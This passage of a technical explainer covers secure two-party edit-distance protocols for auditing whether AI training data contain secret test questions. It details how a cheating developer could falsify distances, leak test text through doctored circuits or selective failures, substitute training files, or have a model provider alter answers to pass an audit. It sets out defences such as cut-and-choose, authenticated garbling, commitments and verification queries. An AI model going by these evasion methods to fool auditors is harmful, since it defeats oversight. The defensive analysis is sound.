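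This was very slow. When Jha and colleagues implemented it in 2008, comparing two 25-letter strings took five and a half minutes. Garbled circuits were much faster. With the whole table as a single circuit, they compared two 100-character strings in 92 seconds, but at 200 characters the circuit used almost 2 GB of memory. They therefore cut the table into blocks, garbled each block separately, and split each border value between the two parties. This reduced the time for 200-character strings to 534 seconds and let them compare 500-character strings in under an hour.

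Huang and colleagues showed in 2011 that a single garbled circuit could handle long strings, which Jha's group had concluded it couldn't. Earlier implementations had stored the whole circuit, but the developer can send each gate as soon as it has garbled it, and the auditor can evaluate the gate and discard it. With this change and the smaller cell, comparing two 200-letter strings took 16.4 seconds for DNA and 18.4 seconds for 8-bit characters. Their largest run compared a 2,000-letter string with a 10,000-letter one, using 1.29 billion non-free gates and finishing in under 223 minutes. The keys were 80 bits long, which is short by today's standards.

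Zhu and Huang made the work for each table cell independent of the strings' length. Adding a letter to a prefix changes its distance from any other string by at most one, so neighbouring entries in the table are always close. They arranged the calculation so that the two numbers entering each minimum differ by −1, 0, 1 or 2, which avoids comparing two 12-bit numbers bit by bit. Their keys represent whole numbers instead of bits, so the evaluator can add and subtract without any encrypted rows, then look up the difference in a small encrypted table. Each cell needs 16 encrypted rows of 16 bytes. For two 4,000-letter genomes, that comes to 4.1 GB, which matches their measurement. The run took 23.7 seconds on a fast local network, compared with 286 seconds and 39.4 GB for the best earlier techniques.

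### Few rounds or little data

The main alternative to garbling is secret sharing, in which the parties split every value into random-looking shares, as Atallah and colleagues did. D'Arco and Troisi needed a private edit distance protocol as a component in *Approximate and Private String Set Intersection* (2026). They picked Zhu and Huang's protocol as the state of the art for garbling, and the one in *Privacy-Preserving Edit Distance Computation Using Secret-Sharing Two-Party Computation* (Vanegas, Cabarcas and Aranha, 2023) for secret sharing.

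With garbled circuits, the parties exchange only a few rounds of messages however large the circuit is, but one must send the whole encrypted circuit. With secret sharing, they can add shared values without communicating, and they send much less data in total. But each comparison takes several rounds of messages, and the parties can't compute a cell of the edit-distance table until they have computed the neighbouring cells it depends on. A plain secret-sharing version needs millions of rounds for 1,000-letter strings and took Gao and colleagues more than seven hours.

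Vanegas and colleagues reduce the waiting by working in small boxes. They compute an entry from entries two or more steps away, so the parties can skip those in between. This takes more multiplications but fewer rounds, and it cut the running time by 81% for honest-but-curious parties. The protocol remains very sensitive to network delay. Gao and colleagues report that Vanegas's group took about 35 minutes for 1,000 letters on a network with a delay of 0.3 milliseconds. When Gao's group ran the same code with a delay of 1 millisecond, it took an hour and 46 minutes.

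Gao and colleagues built SecurED in both forms. For 1,000 letters on the local network, the garbled version took 0.7 seconds and sent 255 MB, while the plain secret-sharing version sent half as much data but took 18 minutes. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, typical of a long-distance connection, the garbled version took 8 seconds and the secret-sharing version took almost 12 hours. An auditor and a developer in different cities would clearly want garbling, unless data transfer was extremely expensive.

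A third approach is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on the other's encrypted data with hardly any exchange of messages. *Leuvenshtein* (2025) reduces the work to one "bootstrap" per cell, a slow operation that reduces the noise in an encrypted value so that the computation can continue. The number of cells is still the product of the strings' lengths, so the work grows at the same rate as with the other methods.

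The table below shows the field's progress. Its last column divides the number of cells in the full edit-distance table by the running time.

| Protocol | Letters | Time on a local network | Data sent | Cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atallah and colleagues, 2003 (timed in 2008) | 25 × 25 | 5.5 minutes | – | 2 |
| Jha and colleagues, 2008 | 200 × 200 | 534 seconds | 371 MB | 75 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | 200 × 200 | 16.4 seconds | 49 MB | 2,400 |
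| Zhu and Huang, 2022 | 4,000 × 4,000 | 23.7 seconds | 4.1 GB | 675,000 |
| Vanegas and colleagues, 2023 (timed in 2025) | 1,000 × 1,000 | 106 minutes | 4.2 GB | 160 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 (garbled version) | 4,000 × 4,000 | 11.4 seconds | 3.4 GB | 1,400,000 |

All of these runs assume honest-but-curious parties. The speeds from before 2025 are historical figures, unsuitable for budgeting an audit today, because they come from different machines with different key lengths.

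Even the improvement from Zhu and Huang's protocol to SecurED is hard to interpret, because the two were timed on different machines. Gao and colleagues ran SecurED on a server with 256 GB of memory, but they took the 23.7 seconds for the earlier protocol from Zhu and Huang's paper. Zhu and Huang had used single-core cloud machines rented for three cents an hour. The amount of data exchanged, which doesn't depend on the machine, fell by only about 20%.

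### SecurED's shortcut

SecurED is faster partly because it skips most of the table, using an observation Esko Ukkonen published in 1985. Each insertion or deletion counts as one edit and moves the path through the table to a neighbouring diagonal. If the strings have equal lengths, the path starts and ends on the main diagonal, so moving k diagonals away and back takes at least 2k edits. When the distance is at most T, the best path therefore stays within T/2 diagonals of the main one, and the parties can ignore everything outside that band.

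For ATCGA and TCGTC, whose distance is 3, the band contains 13 of the 25 cells. The saving is much greater for long strings that are nearly the same. If two 4,000-letter strings are at most 200 edits apart, the band contains 5% of the table.

The parties don't know the distance in advance, so they may get a wrong answer by choosing too narrow a band or waste work by choosing too wide a one. Gao and colleagues tested SecurED on segments of about 3,500 letters from one human gene, with distances from 37 to 172. A bound of 10% of the length, or 350, was safe for every pair but much larger than most of them needed.

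SecurED therefore starts with a quick secure calculation that finds a tighter bound, called T′. It looks for a good path through the table, though not necessarily the best one. It cuts the table into segments of around 50 letters and allows only substitutions within each one, so it only has to count mismatches along each diagonal. At the end of a segment, it picks the diagonal that needs the fewest edits, including those needed to move there. Because the resulting path is a valid way to turn one string into the other, T′ is never smaller than the true distance. Both parties then learn T′ and use it to set the width of the band for the exact calculation. T′ was usually 40% to 60% of the original bound, which cut the time and data for the exact calculation by 50% to 70%.

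### Why the shortcut breaks the definition

Gao and colleagues define their ideal functionality as giving both parties only the edit distance. But in the real protocol, the parties also see T′. To meet the definition, a simulator would have to produce a convincing T′ from only the auditor's string and the distance, which is not possible in general.

Suppose the auditor holds GACATTACGCA. The developer might hold GACTTACGCAA, an example from Gao and colleagues. The distance is two, because deleting the fourth letter of the auditor's string and adding an A at the end produces the developer's. The quick calculation overestimates this distance and gives a T′ of 3. The developer might instead hold TACATTACGCT, which is two substitutions away. The quick calculation counts substitutions exactly, so T′ is 2. The simulator receives the same string and distance in both cases even though T′ differs,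 so it fails for the same reason as with the second-letter leak in the previous section.

The example also shows that T′ leaks information about the strings. A T′ close to the distance suggests that the strings differ mostly by substitutions, and a larger one suggests insertions or deletions. An auditor with a list of candidate texts could calculate T′ for each and rule out those that don't match.

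Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and defend the protocol with measurements. Across 1,275 pairs of sequences, the correlation between T′ and the true distance was 0.95, and a linear formula predicted T′ from the distance with an error of about 7%. They conclude that T′ adds little to what the parties already learn from the distance, and that the protocol is "secure in practice". They also say they have no formal proof and list the question as open.

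They are probably right that the leak is small for this kind of data. If the distance is 100, an error of 7% leaves perhaps 30 plausible values for T′, so revealing it gives away about five bits, while a 3,500-letter DNA sequence contains 7,000 bits. But the definition covers all pairs of strings, and a good average fit on segments of one human gene doesn't rule out pairs for which T′ reveals much more. English text may well behave differently. When people copy a test question onto a website, they may drop a sentence or add a paragraph, and the quick calculation handles insertions and deletions worst. An audit might also involve thousands of runs, each leaking a little.

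The high correlation becomes a problem if, as the previous section suggested, only the auditor is supposed to get the result. In SecurED, the developer would see T′ before the exact calculation starts, and could use it to estimate the distance and then quit.

### Repairing it

The simplest repair is to change what the parties agree to compute. If the agreed output is the pair (distance, T′), the simulator receives T′ and no longer has to guess it. The protocol can then have an ordinary security proof without any change to its code. The parties now know that they are revealing T′, but they must still decide whether it is safe to reveal.

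Another repair keeps the original output but changes how the parties find the band. They start with a small bound on the distance, and so a narrow band, run the secure calculation, and reveal only whether the answer fits within the bound. If it doesn't, they double the bound and try again. Each yes or no depends only on the distance, so a simulator that knows the distance can reproduce all of them. Because the bounds double, all the attempts together take at most about twice as much work as the last one. Gao and colleagues consider a similar method, a binary search for the bound, but reject it as slower than theirs and don't mention that it would remove the leak. Both parties still have to be entitled to the distance, because the number of attempts reveals its rough size.

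For AI data, it may be best to set a public bound on the distance and not raise it afterward. Two unrelated documents have a distance not far below their full length, so a narrow band can't give their exact distance, but an auditor looking for near-duplicates doesn't need it. The parties can agree on a function that returns the distance if it is at most 10% of the length, and otherwise returns only "more than 10%". The band is then the same for every pair of a given length, so its width reveals nothing beyond that length.

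A fixed band would be slower than SecurED if the rest of the protocol stayed the same. In the plain secret-sharing version, a fixed 10% band took 46 minutes for 1,000 letters, against 18 minutes with T′. But Gao and colleagues note that their method could be combined with Zhu and Huang's more efficient cells, and a fixed band could be too. At 256 bytes per cell, a 10% band for two 4,000-letter strings would need about 0.4 GB, roughly an eighth of what SecurED sends.

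## What happens when a party departs from the protocol

Nearly every running time in the previous section is based on the assumption that both parties follow the protocol. When the auditor evaluates a garbled circuit, it trusts that the developer garbled the function they agreed on. The auditor may be wrong to trust this if the developer's test score depends on the answer.

### When it is safe to assume that nobody cheats

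Huang and colleagues consider the honest-but-curious model appropriate in two situations. In the first, the parties trust each other but cannot legally share data, or they want to protect their secrets against a future break-in. In the second, a party would struggle to change its software unnoticed because of internal controls or attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software is running.

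Some AI comparisons fit the first situation. For example, two allied governments' testing institutes might want to know whether their secret tests overlap, but secrecy rules forbid them to exchange the questions. Rival developers don't fit because if one is selling data to the other, the seller gains when the overlap looks small. A developer under audit has an even stronger motive to cheat.

Internal controls don't help much either. They protect a company from its own staff, but the managers who would have to approve an altered protocol would benefit from it. Hardware attestation is more promising, but it requires trusting the hardware's maker.

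### What a cheating garbler can do

Suppose the developer garbles the circuit and the auditor evaluates it, as before, to compare two 500-character documents. The distance takes nine bits. The developer supplies the table that translates the final keys into bits, so it can swap the meanings of the two keys for the highest bit. A distance of 3 (000000011) then becomes 259 (100000011), and a near-copy of a test question looks like an unrelated document.

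That trick also makes some unrelated documents look close, which might raise suspicion. A more careful cheat would alter a gate near the output so that all four of its encrypted rows contain the key for 1. Every distance below 256 then goes up by 256, and larger ones stay the same. The auditor can't detect the change because it opens only one row of each gate, and the key inside looks random either way.

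The developer could also use the circuit to steal the auditor's text. A gate can output one of its inputs unchanged, so a doctored circuit can copy part of the auditor's string to the output. The nine-bit output is large enough to hold one character of ordinary text. If the auditor reports each "distance" back, the developer can recover a 500-character question in 500 runs, one character at a time. An audit that compares every question with thousands of documents would provide enough runs.

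### When a crash reveals a bit

The developer can learn something about the auditor's data even if the auditor never reports a distance. In a *selective failure* attack, the developer makes the run crash only if the data have a certain property.

This is easiest to do in the oblivious transfer that gives the auditor its input keys. For the first bit of the auditor's first letter, the developer offers a valid key for 0 and junk for 1. In the encoding used earlier, that bit is 0 for A and C, so the run finishes for those letters and crashes for G and T. The developer sees whether the run finishes and so narrows that letter from four possibilities to two.

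A developer that garbles the whole circuit dishonestly can make the crash depend on almost any property of the auditor's string, such as whether it contains a sentence from a particular exam. Each retry after a crash lets the developer test another property, so the parties should agree to limit the number of retries.

The auditor can defend against the attack on input keys by splitting each input bit into 40 random bits whose XOR equals the real one. If the developer sabotages the key for one of them, the run crashes half the time, whatever the real bit is. Any 39 of the bits reveal nothing about the real one, so the developer must sabotage all 40 to learn it, and then the run almost always crashes regardless of its value. This defence doesn't protect against sabotaged gates inside the circuit, which need the stronger repairs described below.

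### Taking the result and leaving

A party can also follow every instruction until it has the result, then disconnect before the other party gets it. Cryptographers call a protocol *fair* if it prevents this. Cleve's theorem, mentioned earlier, rules out fairness for some functions, including edit distance.

To see why, suppose a fair protocol for edit distance existed. Each party could draw one of the four DNA letters at random and run the protocol on the two letters. Whichever letter one party submits, the other party's random letter matches it with probability 1/4, so the distance is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. The parties would then have a weighted coin that neither could influence, even by quitting.

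Cleve's argument shows that such a coin is impossible. Let the protocol have r messages. After each message, each party has a fallback result that it would output if the other side quit then. Before the first message the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree with probability (1/4)<sup>2</sup> + (3/4)<sup>2</sup> = 5/8. After the last message they always agree. The probability of agreement rises by 3/8 over r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 3/(8r) or more.

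Around that message, one party knows more about the outcome than the other's fallback output reflects. It can quit if it dislikes what it sees, which shifts the odds by an amount of order 1/r. Doubling the number of messages only halves this advantage, so no practical number makes it negligible.

Giving the result only to the auditor, as suggested earlier, doesn't suit two rivals who both want to know their overlap, but they can discourage quitting. Each could pay a deposit and lose it by disconnecting, or they could appoint a referee who acts only if someone quits.

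The problem is worse if the parties exchange text as well as a number. D'Arco and Troisi's private matching protocol assumes honest-but-curious parties, who send each other their strings if the strings are close enough. The party that receives the other's string first can then withhold its own.

### Giving the result only to the evaluator

Huang and colleagues describe a partial remedy with little overhead. Only the evaluator receives the result, and the garbler learns nothing about it, not even whether the run finished. The parties also use an oblivious transfer secure against malicious parties, so the evaluator cannot obtain both keys for an input bit.

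A cheating auditor can then learn only the distance, because it has one key for each wire and can only evaluate the circuit or stop. A cheating developer learns nothing about the test, because it sees neither a stolen character nor a crash. This holds only if the auditor also keeps quiet afterwards. If it publishes a score for each question, or abandons the audit after a series of crashes, the developer learns something about the test.

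This arrangement protects both sides' data but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The developer can still garble the wrong function, which would give the auditor a false distance. Huang and colleagues say their arrangement is insufficient when the garbler may want to trick the evaluator, which is the usual worry in an audit.

Swapping the roles would suit an audit better. The auditor would garble the circuit and keep the translation table. The developer would evaluate the circuit and send back the final keys, which it can't read without the table. To claim a false distance in Zhu and Huang's scheme, the developer would have to guess a key it has never seen. With 300 possible distances and about 2<sup>87</sup> possible keys, a guess would succeed less than once in 10<sup>23</sup> tries.

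The auditor can now trust that the distance is correct for the text the developer submitted, though the developer may have submitted the wrong text. The developer is still at risk because the auditor could garble a circuit that copies part of the developer's text into the result. For 4,000-character strings, this leaks up to 12 bits per run, or about 1.5 megabytes in a million runs. A developer might accept this risk with an auditor whose business depends on its reputation, but is unlikely to accept it with a competitor.

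The parties can also run the protocol twice, swapping roles in between, and then use a small secure computation to test whether the two results match. Payman Mohassel and Matthew Franklin proposed this method, called dual execution, in 2006, and Huang, Katz and Evans adapted it in 2012. It takes about twice the work of running the protocol once. An honest party never accepts a false result, but a cheater can learn at most one extra bit per dual execution, from whether the results match.

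### Cut-and-choose

To prevent the remaining leaks, the developer must prove, without revealing the keys the auditor will use, that it garbled the agreed function. In *cut-and-choose*, the developer garbles the same function many times with different keys. The auditor picks some of the circuits at random, checks them completely, and then evaluates the others. A checked circuit can't be used for the real computation, but it gives evidence about whether the others were garbled correctly.

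Suppose the developer garbles ten circuits, and the auditor checks nine and evaluates the other. If the developer sabotages one circuit, the auditor misses it only if it leaves that circuit unchecked, which has a probability of 1/10. Reducing this probability to one in a million would take a million circuits.

Evaluating several circuits works much better, as long as one correct circuit is enough to give the auditor the right answer. Suppose the auditor checks five of the ten and evaluates the other five. If the developer sabotages fewer than five, the auditor evaluates at least one good circuit. If the developer sabotages more than five, the auditor checks at least one bad circuit. To cheat successfully, the developer must therefore sabotage exactly the five that the auditor will evaluate. There are 252 ways to choose five circuits from ten, so the probability of success is 1/252. With 20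 circuits, half of them checked, it falls to 1/184,756. With 40 circuits and a coin toss to decide whether to check each one, it is 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion.

Zhu and Huang built a malicious-secure edit-distance protocol in this way. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The parties toss coins together to create a random seed for each circuit. The developer must derive all of a circuit's keys from its seed.
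2. The auditor receives the seeds of the circuits it will check through oblivious transfer, so the developer doesn't know which ones they are.
3. The developer garbles all the circuits and sends a hash of each, a short fingerprint that would change if the circuit did.
4. The auditor rebuilds the circuits it is checking from their seeds and compares the hashes. It stops if any of them differ.
5. The auditor reveals which circuits it didn't check. The developer sends those in full, and the auditor evaluates them.

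The joint coin tosses fix a weakness that matters only if a party is dishonest. In the honest-but-curious version, the auditor recognises a correctly opened row by a tag of 40 zeros. A wrong row has the same tag by chance about once in a trillion times, but a malicious developer could try seeds until it found a circuit where this happens.

Other checks make each party use the same string in every circuit. Without them, an auditor evaluating 20 circuits could enter 20 different strings and get 20 distances from one run.

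If the evaluated circuits give different answers, the auditor needs to know which is correct. Zhu and Huang arranged the keys so that any conflict exposes the developer's input. The keys for 0 and 1 on a wire differ by a secret, δ, and the auditor can translate the output keys of every circuit into a common form. If one circuit yields a valid key for 0 and another a valid key for 1 on the same output wire, XORing them gives δ. With δ, the auditor can decode the developer's input keys, recover its string and calculate the distance directly.

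The auditor outputs that distance without complaining to the developer. Whether the circuits conflict may depend on the auditor's string, so a complaint could reveal one bit of information about it. The proof requires that the auditor's messages, including whether and when it stops, not depend on its data.

Zhu and Huang timed only the honest-but-curious version, so the figures here for the protected version are estimates. With 40 circuits, the auditor evaluates about 20, and the developer must send all 20 in full. At 4.1 GB each for two 4,000-letter strings, that is 82 GB. One comparison over their slower connection took three minutes in the honest-but-curious version. It would take about an hour in the protected version, plus the time to garble and check the extra circuits. Checking a circuit and evaluating it take different amounts of work, so Zhu and Huang save some of this work by adjusting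 how many circuits the auditor checks.

The work per comparison falls sharply if the parties make many comparisons with the same circuit, as an audit would. For 1,000 comparisons, the developer could garble 10,000 circuits. The auditor checks 5,000 at random and randomly divides the rest into 1,000 groups of five, one per comparison. The developer can falsify a result only if every circuit in some group is bad. If it sabotages b circuits and the auditor checks none of them, the expected number of such groups is 1,000 × C(b, 5) / C(5000, 5), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance that all b circuits escape checking is about 2<sup>−b</sup>. The product of these two numbers is largest when b is 9 or 10, at about one in 100 trillion. Each comparison now needs five full circuits, or about 20 GB.

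### Authenticated garbling

In 2017, Xiao Wang, Samuel Ranellucci and Jonathan Katz introduced *authenticated garbling*, which needs only one circuit. A garbler can gain by tampering with an ordinary circuit because it knows what every row means. In authenticated garbling, the two parties create the circuit together, so neither knows what the rows mean.

Each wire has a secret mask, a random bit that hides the wire's real value. The mask is the XOR of two bits, one held by each party. Each party also has a tag for its own bit, and it can't forge a tag for a different bit because the tag depends on a key held by the other party. When the auditor opens a row, it finds the developer's contribution to the masked output and the tag for that contribution, and stops if the two don't match.

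A developer can still corrupt a row, but it doesn't know which real values lead to that row. If the auditor crashes, the developer learns only that the masked values led to the corrupted row, and the masks are random. A selective failure therefore reveals nothing about the real values, and the developer can't choose what the result will be.

Preparing the masks and tags once took much of the time, but the parties can do this before they have their data. The amount of data sent has also fallen. In 2023, Hongrui Cui and three colleagues published a version that sends under 20% more data per gate than the best ordinary garbling for binary circuits.

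Zhu and Huang's savings don't carry over directly to authenticated garbling, which normally works with bits, because their keys represent whole numbers. The best binary circuit in their tests needed 39.4 GB for two 4,000-letter strings, so an authenticated version would need between 40 and 50 GB. That is about half of what cut-and-choose needs for a single comparison, but twice what it needs per comparison in the batch of 1,000.

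### Authenticated secret sharing

Protocols that split values into shares have a similar weakness. If the developer adds 100 to its share of the final distance, the auditor reconstructs a distance that is 100 too high. The SPDZ family of protocols prevents this by giving every shared value a tag.

For example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching 101. The distance is 30, of which the auditor holds 12 and the developer 18. A secret key is 7, of which the auditor holds 3 and the developer 4. The tag is the key times the distance, 7 × 30 = 210, which wraps around to 8. The parties also hold shares of the tag, 50 and 59.

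To reveal the distance, both parties announce their shares of it. Each then multiplies its share of the key by the announced distance and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The auditor gets 50 − 3 × 30 = −40, and the developer gets 59 − 4 × 30 = −61. These add up to −101, which counts as 0, so the check passes.

If the developer announces 19 instead of 18, the distance appears to be 31. The two numbers are now −43 and −65, which add up to −108, or −7 modulo 101. To make the check pass, the developer would have to add 7, the secret key, to its number. It must commit to its number before it sees the auditor's, so it can only guess. It has about a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly in this toy example, but real protocols use keys long enough to make that practically impossible.

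The parties can add shared values and their tags without communicating. To multiply two values x and y, they use up a new *triple*, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which don't disclose x or y because a and b are random. Each party then calculates its share of xy from the formula ab + db + ea + de. Producing triples that a cheater can't corrupt takes much of the work, but the parties can do it in advance.

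Vanegas and colleagues used two protocols of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Edit Distance Computation Using Secret-Sharing Two-Party Computation*. They compared the letters with Tinier, which works on single bits, and filled in the edit-distance table with SPDZ2k, which works on whole numbers.

SPDZ2k does its arithmetic modulo a power of two, as ordinary processors do. This is faster but would weaken a simple tag. Modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, a cheater that shifts a value by 2<sup>63</sup> needs to know only whether the key is odd or even to forge the tag, and a guess is right half the time. SPDZ2k therefore computes with extra bits to make the guess harder.

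The parties must also convert the result of each letter comparison from bits to whole numbers without letting anyone change it. They do this with random bits they have already shared in both forms. D'Arco and Troisi explain that the converted value keeps its protection against tampering.

The small boxes that Vanegas and colleagues use cut the running time by 81% for honest-but-curious parties but by only 54% for malicious ones. If the original running times are H and M respectively, the improved times are 0.19H and 0.46M. M is presumably at least as large as H, so the improved protocol takes at least 2.4 times as long (0.46/0.19) when it protects against malicious parties. This assumes that both percentages come from strings of similar length. The reduction is probably smaller in the malicious version because the boxes require extra multiplications, which take more work with tags.

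At that ratio, the 1,000-letter run that took Gao and colleagues 106 minutes would take more than four hours with protection against malicious parties. Their own protocol, SecurED, is far faster, but they offer it only for honest-but-curious parties.

Vanegas and colleagues also found that their protocol sent about a hundredth as much data as a malicious-secure protocol based on garbled circuits. But the garbled-circuit protocol used a form of garbling designed for any number of parties, so the result is a poor guide to how theirs compares with the best two-party versions.

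### Covert security

The risk of getting caught may be enough to deter a company from cheating if it has a reputation and a contract to protect. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell defined covert security for such parties in 2007. The definition's *deterrence factor*, ε, is the minimum probability that an honest party catches an attempt to cheat.

They express this by now letting an attacker tell the imaginary accountant that it wants to cheat. With probability ε, she informs the honest party and the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise, she gives the attacker the honest party's input and lets it choose the honest party's result.

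The simple form of cut-and-choose, with one circuit evaluated and the rest checked, comes close to meeting this definition. With λ circuits, ε is about 1 − 1/λ, so ten circuits give 0.9. The developer must garble all ten circuits and the auditor must check nine, but the amount of data sent barely increases because the auditor can rebuild the nine from their seeds and needs only one circuit in full. The table below compares the options for two 4,000-letter strings. The 4.1 GB figure is a measurement, and the others are estimates. The last column assumes that the parties compute only the band of the edit-distance table needed for distances up to 10% of the length.

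| Protection | Circuits garbled | Circuits sent | Data, full table | Data, 10% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious | 1 | 1 | 4.1 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Covert, ε = 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 4.1 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Malicious, cut-and-choose, single comparison | 40 | 20 | 82 GB | 8 GB |
| Malicious, cut-and-choose, each of 1,000 comparisons | 10 | 5 | 20 GB | 2 GB |
| Malicious, authenticated garbling | 1 | 1 | 40–50 GB | 4–5 GB |

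Whether a given ε deters cheating depends on the stakes. Let G be what a developer gains by cheating undetected, and P the penalty if the auditor catches it. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − ε)G − εP, so it doesn't pay if

P > G(1 − ε)/ε.

With two circuits, ε is 1/2 and the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. With ten circuits, the penalty only has to exceed a ninth of that gain. If hiding contamination were worth $50 million to a developer, a penalty of $5.6 million would be enough with ten circuits.

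Some covert protocols meet only a weaker definition, under which the attacker obtains the honest party's input even when it is caught. If the attacker wants that input, it gains G either way, so the penalty must exceed G/ε to deter it. For the same gain of $50 million, the penalty must exceed $55.6 million, ten times as much as under the stronger definition. An auditor worried about theft of its test should therefore check which definition a protocol satisfies.

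A developer that has to falsify ten separate comparisons escapes detection with probability (1 − ε)<sup>10</sup>, which is less than one in a thousand even when ε is 1/2. But it may need to falsify only one comparison, such as the one that would expose a copied test.

The penalty also requires proof, because otherwise the developer can deny cheating and a dishonest auditor can invent an accusation. If the developer signs each circuit's hash, a signed hash that doesn't match its seed is evidence a court can check. The auditor should also get the seeds by oblivious transfer, as in Zhu and Huang's protocol. If the auditor had to ask for them openly, the developer could see when it was about to be caught and blame a network failure.

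The main objection to covert security is that some parties will accept the risk of being caught. If a failed audit would cost a company a billion dollars, the penalty P at ε = 0.9 must exceed $111 million to deter cheating, and a company close to bankruptcy may be unable to pay that. A state may ignore a foreign court, in which case P is close to zero and no ε below 1 will deter it. Even a penalty that is paid doesn't restore the secrecy of a leaked test.

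In these cases the parties should use a protocol that is secure against malicious behaviour. For a batch of 1,000 near-duplicate checks, this takes 2 GB of data per comparison, about five times the 0.4 GB needed for covert security. That increase is modest for an auditor that can't count on collecting a fine.

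## Why the protocol cannot tell whether the data are real

Protection against malicious parties stops a developer from falsifying the comparison, but it doesn't stop them from submitting the wrong text. Even an imaginary trusted accountant doing the comparison would accept that text.

Suppose an auditor holds 500 secret questions, and a developer has trained a model on ten million files, 40 of which contain some of those questions. The developer replaces the 40 files with harmless text before running the protocol, which finds no near-copies and returns "no overlap". This result is correct for the files the developer submitted, and neither side learns anything else. All of the protocol's guarantees hold, but the auditor has learned nothing about the data used to train the model.

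The developer can submit misleading data without knowing the test questions. It could leave out sources where test questions tend to turn up, such as exam forums and logs of earlier evaluations, or submit an encyclopedia instead of its training data. It could also submit the wrong data by mistake, such as the cleaned version of a dataset when it trained on the original. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues warn in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) that parties to an audit "might inadvertently or maliciously alter their inputs".

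Substitution matters less for genomes. A patient who wants to know her risk of a disease usually gains nothing by submitting someone else's DNA, because the answer would be useless to her. If the hospital doubts her, it can sequence a fresh blood sample. A man who disputes that he is a child's father is an exception, because he could benefit from a false result. A developer under audit always has a similar incentive to substitute data, since the result could harm it. The auditor also has no way to collect the data independently, as the hospital can by taking blood.

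*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) considers this kind of cheating in model audits, where a developer receives one query and returns its model's answer to a different one, chosen to change the result without looking suspicious. To build a detector, the researchers trained 1,500 models and collected honest and manipulated answers from them.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a provider that changes its model's answers to pass a fairness audit, which compares the model's decisions about two groups. If the smaller group has 100 people, each changed answer moves that group's rate of favourable decisions by one percentage point. A provider with a ten-point gap therefore needs to change only five answers to meet a five-point limit. To catch this, the auditor mixes in verification queries whose answers it already knows,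 and changing any of those answers exposes the provider. But if only a tenth of the queries are verification queries, a provider that changes five answers at random goes undetected 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

An auditor comparing training data could adapt this defence by adding documents that the developer almost certainly used, such as ones the model can recite. If the protocol finds no match for them, the submitted data are probably false. This would expose the encyclopedia, but not the replacement of only 40 files.

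To rely on the result, the auditor needs to establish three things:

- **Sameness:** the data are the same as the data the developer fixed at an earlier date.
- **Use:** the developer really trained this model on them.
- **Completeness:** the developer left nothing out.

### Sameness: a hash tree

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that others can detect later changes. Developers can commit to a whole training set with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For four documents, d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>4</sub>, it works as follows:

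1. The developer attaches a random number to each document and hashes the result. This gives four leaves, h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>4</sub>.
2. It hashes the leaves in pairs, so that h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) and h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>).
3. It hashes those two values together to get the root, H(h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>), and publishes it. The root is typically 32 bytes long, however many documents there are.

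To show later that d<sub>3</sub> belongs to the set, the developer reveals d<sub>3</sub>, its random number, h<sub>4</sub> and h<sub>12</sub>. The auditor calculates h<sub>3</sub>, then h<sub>34</sub>, then the root, and checks that it matches the published root. Changing one letter of d<sub>3</sub> would change all three values. For a billion documents, the developer would need to reveal only 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. Without the random numbers, an auditor who saw h<sub>4</sub> could test a guess at d<sub>4</sub> by hashing it and comparing the result with h<sub>4</sub>.

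In a private audit, the developer can't reveal d<sub>3</sub>. It can reveal h<sub>3</sub> and the path, and the garbled circuit can then check that the developer's document hashes to h<sub>3</sub>. With the common hash function SHA-256, the check takes about 22,600 non-free gates per 64 bytes, or 1.4 million for a 4,000-character document. That adds roughly 45 MB to the 0.4 GB estimated earlier for a comparison limited to near-duplicates. If the developer publishes all the leaves (320 MB for ten million files), the auditor can also insist on a comparison with every file.

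A commitment made on the day of the audit fixes whatever the developer chooses to submit that day. So the developer should publish the root before training starts and before it knows what the auditor will look for.

Hashing takes a lot of work when the secure computation covers a whole training set at once. Lycklama and colleagues avoid hashing in Arc, a system for auditing models that several parties, such as banks, train together by secure computation. Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the data are 3 and 5, and arithmetic is modulo 101. The polynomial is 3B + 5B<sup>2</sup>, and the owner publishes a short commitment to it. At the audit, the owner enters the data again as secret shares before the parties draw a random value for B, say 10. The true data give 530, which is 25 modulo 101. If the owner has changed the 5 to a 6, the altered data give 24, and the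 owner can't prove that the committed polynomial has that value at B = 10.

Two different polynomials with d coefficients can agree at no more than d values of B. Real systems choose B at random from more than 2<sup>250</sup> numbers, so a cheater has practically no chance of getting a value where the polynomials agree. The calculation also takes little computation, because the parties only add shares and multiply them by public numbers. The real protocol adds a random mask so that the answer reveals nothing about the data.

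In the honest-but-curious version, with three computing parties on a local network, secure training of an image classifier took 15 hours. Arc's checks added 4 minutes, compared with 9.8 hours for checks based on hashing. For BERT, a language model with 85 million parameters, the researchers estimate that training would take 5.4 days, and that Arc's checks would add 11 minutes, compared with 1.1 days for hashing.

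Arc is designed to handle parties that cheat in any way, but it assumes that at least one party supplying inputs or receiving outputs is honest, and that at least one computer in each secure computation is too. An AI developer normally owns the data, the training computers and the model. Arc's ideal functionality has a special case for an adversary with that much control, which can privately train any model on any data and present the two as a matching pair. The developer must therefore prove separately that the data really produce the model, and Lycklama and colleagues leave that proof to other methods.

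### Use: proofs about training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early method for large language models. The developer gives a verifier its data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They then rely on three checks:

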